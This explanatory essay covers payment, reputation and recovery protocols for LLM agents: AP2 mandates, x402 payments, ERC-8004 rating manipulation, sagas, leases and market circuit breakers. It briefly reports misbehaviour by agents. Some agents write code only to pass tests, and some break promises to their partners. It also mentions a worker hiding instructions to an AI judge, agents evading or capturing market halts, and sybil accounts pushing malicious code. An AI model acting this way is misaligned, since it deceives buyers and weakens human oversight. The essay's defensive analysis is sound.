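The new standards handle the third claim, authority, best. AP2 uses signed permissions called mandates. Google launched it in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. She won't be there to approve the purchase, so she signs her conditions in advance. The table follows version 0.2 of the standard, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

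| Step | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user approves two open mandates, one with conditions on the purchase and one with limits on the payment | The user |
| 2 | The ticket seller draws up an order with the seats and the price | The seller |
| 3 | The agent completes two closed mandates, one for the order and one for the payment, both tied to the seller's order by a code calculated from it | The agent |
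| 4 | The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandates and releases a payment credential | Nobody |
| 5 | The seller checks the purchase mandates against its order and asks its payment processor for the money | Nobody |
| 6 | The card issuer approves, and the processor sends a payment receipt | The processor |
| 7 | The seller sends a receipt for the order | The seller |

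AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker because a language model runs it. The screen where the user approves the mandates must not depend on a language model, and ordinary code must do all the checking. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. In the version for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard, the purchase mandate includes the seller's full signed order (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*, 2026), so neither side can later produce a different price.

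Since code has to check every condition, "close to the main stage" must be translated into something like a list of rows. If the agent picks the wrong rows and the user approves them without looking, every signature will still be valid even though the seats are bad.

An agent might also use one open mandate at two sellers. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first seller has rejected it, but this rule works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 is designed not to trust the agent. Each seller sees only its own sale, much as each crossing's manager sees only its own reservations, but a company that holds the user's card details could notice both payments.

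If the purchase goes wrong, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw and approved. Under AP2, the payment networks decide who bears the loss.

### Stated intentions

A signature can't prove what an agent will do next, and asking the agent doesn't help much. Some of the coding agents that Khatua and colleagues studied broke promises to their partners even though they had nothing to gain, and an agent that works for a different owner than its partner may well gain from breaking them.

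A more reliable approach is to replace the statement of intent with a commitment. The x402 payment protocol, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, does this for small purchases such as a single database query. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) describes how it works. The agent asks for the data, and the server replies with the web's standard status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address for the money. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, has it settled on a blockchain (a public ledger copied across many computers) and returns the data. Usually a company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the fee.

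The agent has now paid, but the seller has only promised to deliver. Some early software had the opposite fault. One project marked an agent's work as complete even when the payment had failed, and its developers fixed this by taking payment before starting the job. That protects the seller. A buyer who loses five cents on a useless answer can go elsewhere, but one who pays $500 in advance for a report needs more protection.

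Google, Visa and Stripe all back rival payment standards, but x402 has by far the most traffic, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026).

### Reputation for less than a cent

ERC-8004, a standard in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, has three registries meant to help agents judge strangers. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description, and customers leave scores in the reputation registry. The validation registry is for independent checks of completed work. A checker might repeat the job, after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports the result falsely. It might instead supply a mathematical proof that a certain model produced the output, or use hardware attestation.

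In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry running on any of the three. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that offered at least one service.

An owner may not rate its own agent, but it can open a new account and rate the agent from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever hired the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Scores can be almost any number, and the built-in summary is a plain average. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to an average of t, an attacker needs a single rating of

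(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Even when scores are restricted to between 0 and 100, a few ratings can shift an agent's average. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, and the median agent needs one. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median score, which a single extreme rating can't shift far. But an attacker who adds five false ratings to four honest ones controls the median too. On Base, where a rating typically costs 0.27 cents, those five would cost about 1.35 cents.

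A buyer that relies on these scores can lose far more than that. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the registry sets no limit on how much a buyer may stake on a good score.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This flagged 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base as probable fakes. When the flagged reviewers were excluded, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left. The method may flag some honest reviewers, because a company that manages agents for many customers often funds them all from one account.

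Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of payment with each rating. Vaziry and colleagues would go further and infer an agent's reputation from how often others pay it. An owner could game either method by paying its own agent from a second account and sending the money back.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base over 280 days and found that this kind of circular payment was common. In 21% of the payments, an account paid itself or the money went round a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts, which may be innocent, such as a platform's internal bookkeeping. Of the $44.1 million that changed hands, they could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, though independent trade could be worth as much as $20.3 million. Anyone could reproduce the whole record for about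 $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment, and the facilitators would pay those fees.

### A survey of the whole system

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of this infrastructure, reports 386,665 ERC-8004 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains as of August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. A large number of registered agents therefore doesn't mean that anyone is hiring them.

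Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total. The average payment was 5.5 cents, and there were about five sellers for every buyer. They describe this as an active payment market, but they didn't test whether buyers and sellers were independent of each other. Ling and colleagues' results for the preceding months give good reason to doubt that most of them were.

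Even the number of agents is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 on Base in May from the registry's records. Jin and colleagues used totals from a public index and got 40,591 in August.

They also sampled 605 accounts linked to agents that offer tools to other agents, and 445 of these had made at least one transaction in 2026. They then classified 377 problems that developers had reported in 75 software projects. The largest group, with 118 reports, concerned missing security controls, such as a tool that let an agent run any command on its host computer. Just over half of the reports led to a fix or useful advice. Nine concerned payments, and only one of those got such a response.

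### Work that no meter can measure

A grid operator can check a power plant's output with a meter that the operator controls. A database query can be almost as easy to check, since the buyer gets the answer at once and can often tell whether it is the right kind of answer. A research report is harder to check, because the buyer has to repeat much of the work it paid an agent to do to find out whether the sources exist and support the conclusions. Proof that a particular model wrote the report doesn't help, because even a good model can get these things wrong.

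How well an agent negotiates is even harder to check. If an agent buys a shipment of steel for $90,000, its owner can check the price but not whether a better negotiator would have paid $80,000. Measuring the agent's contribution requires knowing what would have happened without it, and the paper mills in Maine exploited the same difficulty.

Buyers can test the work, as they do with software. Tests are easy to repeat, but they miss whatever they don't cover, and many of Vaid's agents wrote programs only to pass them. Hiding the tests makes it harder for agents to do this. For example, a buyer of research could include a few questions whose answers it already knows, provided the agent can't tell them apart from the rest.

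Escrow suits larger jobs. A third party holds the payment and releases it once the buyer or an inspector accepts the work. This stops a seller from taking the money and delivering nothing, but somebody still has to judge quality. Escrow also gives the buyer a reason to lie, since a buyer who rejects a good report can read it without paying.

For many small jobs, checking a sample is cheaper than checking every job. A one-minute check by a person paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents, nine times the average x402 payment. Checking one job in 100 reduces the average cost to half a cent per job. But to deter an agent that saves 5 cents by faking a job, the penalty must then be more than $5, or more than $10 if inspectors spot only half of the fakes they check. An agent that can abandon its name and start again will lose that much only if somebody already holds a large enough deposit from it.

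The fourth option is to have a second agent judge the work. Jin and colleagues used language models to classify the developers' reports, which provides some evidence about how often such judges err. Two models independently judged how projects had responded to 376 reports, choosing from four answers, and disagreed on 90. If each report had one right answer, at least one model was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 90 of the 752 verdicts (about 12%) were wrong. This doesn't count any cases in which both models made the same mistake.

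The judges did worse when a category was easy to misread. One model put 19 reports under failures in blockchain operations and another put 113 there, but only 17 reports were on both lists. The second model had included ordinary software crashes. A third model settled the disagreements, leaving 22 reports in the category. The AI reviewer in one of Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but the cheats were all of one kind, and judging research reports is a vaguer task.

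An agent judge built on the same model as the worker may miss the same errors, and a dishonest worker can hide instructions to the judge in its report. So it is better to have an agent judge screen work first and pass doubtful cases to a person than to have it release $500 from escrow.

### Should verification be built in?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent economy needs checks from the start, because agents will make decisions too fast for people to supervise. In their design, AI overseers watch the market and flag suspicious activity. A second automated layer can freeze accounts and gather evidence, and people decide only the hardest cases. All of this depends on records that nobody can alter. The strongest argument for building in checks early is what happened in the open registries. ERC-8004's designers expected others to build systems for filtering out fake reviewers, but fake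 reviews appeared before those systems were in place.

The most immediate objection is privacy. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each x402 payment sends a web address, a description and a reason unencrypted to the seller and the facilitator. A facilitator could learn that someone's agent bought data on a rare disease and then looked up clinics. Agent cards cause a similar problem, because an agent that shows everyone the same card is easy to track. The IETF's draft standard *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would let an agent reveal only the relevant part of its card.

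Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, calculations that prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a price without disclosing its budget. They also suggest making these proofs unlinkable, which protects honest users but makes it harder to notice that 20 reviewers are the same person. A connected car with 20 pseudonyms raises the same problem, because it can pose as 20 cars.

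The objection about central control is harder to answer. Tomašev and colleagues note that regulators might ban trade with unregistered agents and revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. Whoever issues the credentials would then decide who can do business. Control can also become concentrated on blockchains, which were supposed to prevent this. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator dominated payments made through x402, an open standard, on each of the two blockchains they studied. Such dominance can leave one company able to refuse a payment.

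Because checks cost money, their strictness should depend on how much is at stake. Requiring a credential, an inspector and a deposit for a 5-cent query would make such queries too expensive to sell. ERC-8004 is meant to use customer ratings for cheap jobs and stronger proof for expensive ones. This division is sensible, but it will remain theoretical until the stronger proof is available.

### Fake agents

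Suppose an agent submits malicious code to a software project, and the maintainer hesitates to accept it. If accounts on the site are easy to open, the agent can create ten and use each one to ask for the change. The maintainer then sees what looks like ten users who agree.

Requiring a deposit for each identity makes fake reviewers cost money. Ten of them at $20 each would tie up $200, which is too much to spend on promoting a 5-cent service but very little for someone trying to get malicious code into widely used software. If the deposit is refundable, an attacker who isn't caught gets it all back. A deposit high enough to stop rich attackers would also keep out honest newcomers.

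Registration records each agent but doesn't limit how many there are. One Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents, and a company may have good reasons to run that many. Registration helps when the record also shows who owns each agent, so that a site can count all 182 as one participant. Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of limit, based on an agent's owner or source of funds.

Linking agents to a legal person makes that limit more reliable and gives victims somebody to sue. It also creates a list of who owns which agent, which thieves and governments would want. An attacker can still use a stolen identity, or set up shell companies where that is cheap. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a milder version called proof of personhood, which uses an iris scan or vouching by other members to show that an account belongs to a unique human, without necessarily revealing a name. People could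 still rent out their accounts.

Linking each account to its owner would show the maintainer that the accounts pressing for the change all belong to one party. It wouldn't make the code safe, and it would work only if the site required it of everyone, including volunteers who prefer to contribute under a pseudonym.

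## What would a fail-safe default be for LLM agents?

A car that gets no answer from the intersection manager stops at the line, where it loses only time. An LLM agent often has no such safe stopping point. If it pays for a hotel room and crashes before booking the flight, its owner has a room but no way to get there. If a seller's agent takes the money and then crashes, the buyer has paid for goods that won't arrive.

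Whether an agent can safely stop depends on what the parties have committed to. A transaction is in a safe state when every party can either complete or undo each of its commitments. This is true while an agent is comparing prices, or after it has reserved a room it can release for free. It is no longer true if the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket for a trip it can't finish arranging. Most of the candidates for a default are more than 35 years old. A good one keeps a transaction in safe states for as long as possible and returns it to a safe state when something goes wrong.

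### Refusing unless somebody has given permission

In a 1975 paper on computer security, parts of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder describe fail-safe defaults, the rule that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. They argue that if designers leave someone off a list of people who may enter, that person complains and the designers correct the list, whereas someone left off a list of people who may not enter gets in and perhaps nobody notices.

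Refusing by default works well at the start of an agent's task, but a refusal halfway through can do harm. If the owner's permission runs out after the agent has bought a flight, refusing to pay for a hotel leaves the traveller with nowhere to sleep. Massacci similarly argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that refusing access may no longer be a sufficient default for cars and planes.

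Saltzer and Schroeder also want a system to check every access, and they distrust remembered results because permission can change. An owner who calls off a trip at noon wants the agent to stop buying at noon, so the agent should check its permission before each purchase, not just before the first. If it has lost permission, it should make no new purchases and try to undo the earlier ones.

### Holds that expire

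*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes leases for computers that keep copies of shared files. While a computer holds a lease on a file, for a short period such as ten seconds, the server lets no one change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change. Gray and Cheriton estimated that in one system, ten-second leases would create only 4.5% more server traffic than leases that never expired.

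A hold on an airline seat can work the same way, so that the seat goes back on sale without anyone having to cancel.

The two sides do have to agree roughly on the time. If the airline's clock runs fast, it may sell the seat while the agent still thinks it has a hold. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the holder stop relying on the lease slightly early:

usable time = lease term − message delay − allowance for clock error

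With a 60-second hold, a two-second delay and a three-second allowance, the agent has 55 seconds. If its clock runs fast, it gives up the seat sooner than necessary, which is harmless.

### Escrow with a deadline

Escrow protects both sides while work is under way, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, if the buyer's agent crashes before accepting the work, the money stays locked up for good. Escrow also needs a rule for who gets the money if the buyer hasn't responded by the deadline. Refunding the buyer by default would let him keep good work without paying, simply by not responding, while paying the seller by default would let him deliver rubbish to a buyer whose agent has crashed. A reasonable compromise is to refund the buyer if the seller can't show that he delivered something, and otherwise to pay the seller unless the buyer objects within a few days.

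In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a blockchain system for agents with built-in escrow that also covers chains of services. If one agent transcribes a recording, a second translates it and a third summarises the translation, either all three get paid or none does. This protects the buyer from paying for a half-finished product, but if the third agent fails, the translator has worked for nothing. Translators would presumably raise their prices to cover that risk. Ruan and Zhang have tested only parts of the system and leave disputes about quality for later work.

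### Undoing earlier steps

Databases traditionally protected a long transaction by locking all the data it touched until it finished. Other transactions that needed the same data had to wait, and two transactions could deadlock, each waiting for data the other had locked. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size makes them 16 times as frequent.

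Garcia-Molina and Salem's alternative, the saga, splits a long transaction into steps that each finish and release what they have locked. Each step T has a compensating step C that undoes it. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either every step succeeds, or the system undoes the completed ones in reverse order. Undoing a step reverses only that step's effect and keeps changes others have made since. Suppose an agent books the 41st seat on a plane and ten other people then book, making 51. Cancelling the agent's booking has to subtract one and leave 50, because resetting the count to 40 would erase the other ten bookings.

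A crashed agent can't cancel anything, so a second program has to do it. In one of Garcia-Molina and Salem's designs, a program that restarts after every crash looks for unfinished sagas and completes or undoes them. The program needs a record of each step and how to undo it, and that record must be stored where the crash can't destroy it.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. The system keeps its records outside the models because models can lose track of earlier events. In one planning test, DeepSeek R1 was told at 1:00 that an accident had slowed traffic near the airport. Its new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that makes this kind of mistake might also lose track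 of a booking it needs to cancel.

The tests used models from early 2025 on four planning problems and involved no real bookings. Chang and Geng give no success rates for SagaLLM, so the tests are better evidence that the problem exists than that SagaLLM solves it.

### A flight, a hotel and a car

Suppose an agent has to book a nonrefundable $400 flight, a $300 hotel room with a $50 cancellation fee and a $150 rental car with free cancellation. It can pay for each one as it books, or place free holds on all three and pay at the end. The table shows what the traveller loses if the agent crashes after each step.

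| Last step before the crash | Pays as it goes, nobody cancels | Pays as it goes, a second program cancels | Takes holds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Hotel | $700 | $450 | $0 |
| Car | $0, trip complete | $0, trip complete | $0, but no trip |

Holds prevent the traveller from losing money at this stage, and they don't need a second program. But the agent still has to pay three sellers one after another. If it pays for the flight first and then crashes, the traveller loses $400 again.

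The agent should therefore pay for the car first, then the hotel, and the flight last. If it crashes before the last payment, the traveller loses at most $50, provided the second program cancels. The agent could use the same order without holds, but the flight might sell out while the agent was arranging the rest, and the traveller would lose the $50 more often. With holds, the second program can also finish the booking by paying for whatever is still unpaid before the holds expire, which most travellers would prefer.

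Recovery can also cause damage. If the agent crashes just after paying for the flight and restarts from an earlier saved state, it may have no record of the payment and may buy a second ticket. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such double payments. The agent can prevent them by giving each purchase a number and reusing it when retrying, so that the airline recognises the repeat. According to *UndoBench* (2026), traditional benchmarks can't detect these failures because they don't include deliberately lost confirmations. *UndoBench* adds 36 fault scenarios to test how agents recover.

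### What expiring holds cost

Free holds encourage hoarding. If 50 agents each hold a seat on three flights while their owners choose one, the airlines can't sell 100 seats that nobody will use. Deposits would discourage this, as they do in the queue to connect power plants. An airline could also refuse to renew a hold when other customers want the seat, just as Gray and Cheriton's server grants no new leases on a file while somebody is waiting to change it. But an agent with several identities could let the hold lapse and take it again under another name.

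Short holds reduce hoarding but penalise slow agents. Suppose every hold lasts ten minutes. An agent that needs four minutes to arrange each hold has the flight at minute 4 and the car at minute 12, which leaves two minutes to pay before the flight hold expires. An agent that needs six minutes for each gets the car at minute 18, but its hold on the flight ran out at minute 16. In general, with n bookings that take d minutes each, the first hold has to last

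(n − 1) × d + the time needed to pay

An agent may be slow because it asks its owner before committing to anything. Short holds would then favour owners who let their agents buy without asking, and a safety measure shouldn't encourage that. Gray and Cheriton suggest giving distant computers longer leases to make up for the delay. Sellers could do the same for slow agents, but a fast agent would then gain by pretending to be slow.

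### Acts that nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that can be made good at a cost, and those that are permanent. If 90% of the actions in a task are free to undo, a task with 50 actions contains about five that aren't. The paper argues that only better tools or workflows, such as a booking system with a cancellation function, can reduce the cost of undoing these. A better model can't reduce that cost once the agent has acted, but it may make fewer mistakes that need undoing.

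*Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel that charges for cancelling and a confirmation email, which can't be unsent. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem. This works if the first letter gave the wrong date, but not if it sent somebody's passport number to a stranger.

The safest default is to leave actions that can't be undone until last. *Cordon* (2026) holds back everything an agent tries to send to the outside world until it has checked the whole task, then releases or discards it. But sometimes the agent needs a reply before it can continue. For example, it can't find out whether a hotel has a wheelchair-accessible room without sending the question.

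Even a search can reveal information. If a company's agent looks up flights to a rival's home town, the search site's operator may guess that a takeover is coming. A system that tracks only changes to the airline's records would class the search as harmless, because it changes none of them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labels for how far each action can be undone, which explicitly cover disclosing information.

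*POLAR* (2026) works out how to reverse an action before anyone approves it, so that a person can inspect the recovery plan first. An agent could then ask its owner before taking any action that has no such plan. However, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents offered any way to roll back.

### Halting a whole market

These defaults protect single transactions, but a whole market can also fail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) treats the crash as a warning for agent markets, because automated traders far simpler than LLM agents could set off a collapse faster than people could react.

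A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading. During the crash, one paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Individual shares kept trading, some for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, much as a saga would. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares that apply on all US exchanges at once, so that trading can't move to another exchange.

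A circuit breaker can also make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%, and suspended it within a week. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for agent markets but report no experiments. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource. The mildest response would raise fees or limit how often particular agents can act. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity until somebody had analysed the problem.

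They expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want to hide the triggers. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against relying on a secret design, but they accept secret keys and passwords, which are easier to protect and change. A market could follow both pieces of advice by publishing how its breaker works and keeping the exact thresholds secret, though honest agents would then find it harder to plan for a halt.

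Stock exchanges are an imperfect guide, because a trader who has to stop usually still has his shares or money, while an agent may be halfway through a task. Suppose 13,000 agents are booking trips like the one above, and each spends 12 minutes arranging holds and one minute paying. At any moment, about 1,000 of them are paying. A halt that freezes everything leaves those 1,000 with only parts of their trips, and if it lasts more than ten minutes, the other 12,000 lose all their holds.

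A better halt would refuse new tasks, give agents a minute to finish payments they had already started, and always allow cancellations and refunds. In Dresner and Stone's crash experiments, cars already inside the intersection kept going for a similar reason. The drawback is that if the agents are spending stolen money, the thieves also get another minute to spend it.

The halt also has to reach work that agents have delegated. If an agent has hired another to find hotels, stopping the first doesn't stop the second. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track delegated tasks and to have a safe procedure for resuming them after a false alarm.

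### Who should be able to halt it?

The company that runs a market could react fastest, but if it also sells there, it could use a halt against its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the authority to intervene, and automated systems to handle emergencies that unfold too fast for people. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on their proposal and gives different institutions the jobs of containing dangerous agents and judging disputes.

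The main objection is that whoever controls the halt controls the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the system and disable it or use it as a weapon. An attacker might not even need to capture it if a burst of fake transactions can trigger a halt, just as a few fake cars can force a crossing back to traffic lights.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend requiring two keys for important actions, held by different people, so that no single mistake or betrayal is enough. Requiring two keys to halt agents would make a wrongful halt less likely but would delay a necessary one. One overseer could therefore be allowed to block new tasks for ten minutes, while anything longer or stricter would need a second overseer's agreement.

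The short halt would then expire unless both overseers extended it. This limits what one corrupt overseer can do, as long as he can't order another halt when the first expires. But if an attack cuts off the second overseer, the market reopens during the attack. That risk is probably acceptable in a market for concert tickets, but where agents control power plants, the halt should stay in force until somebody lifts it, with an exception for plants needed to maintain the electricity supply.
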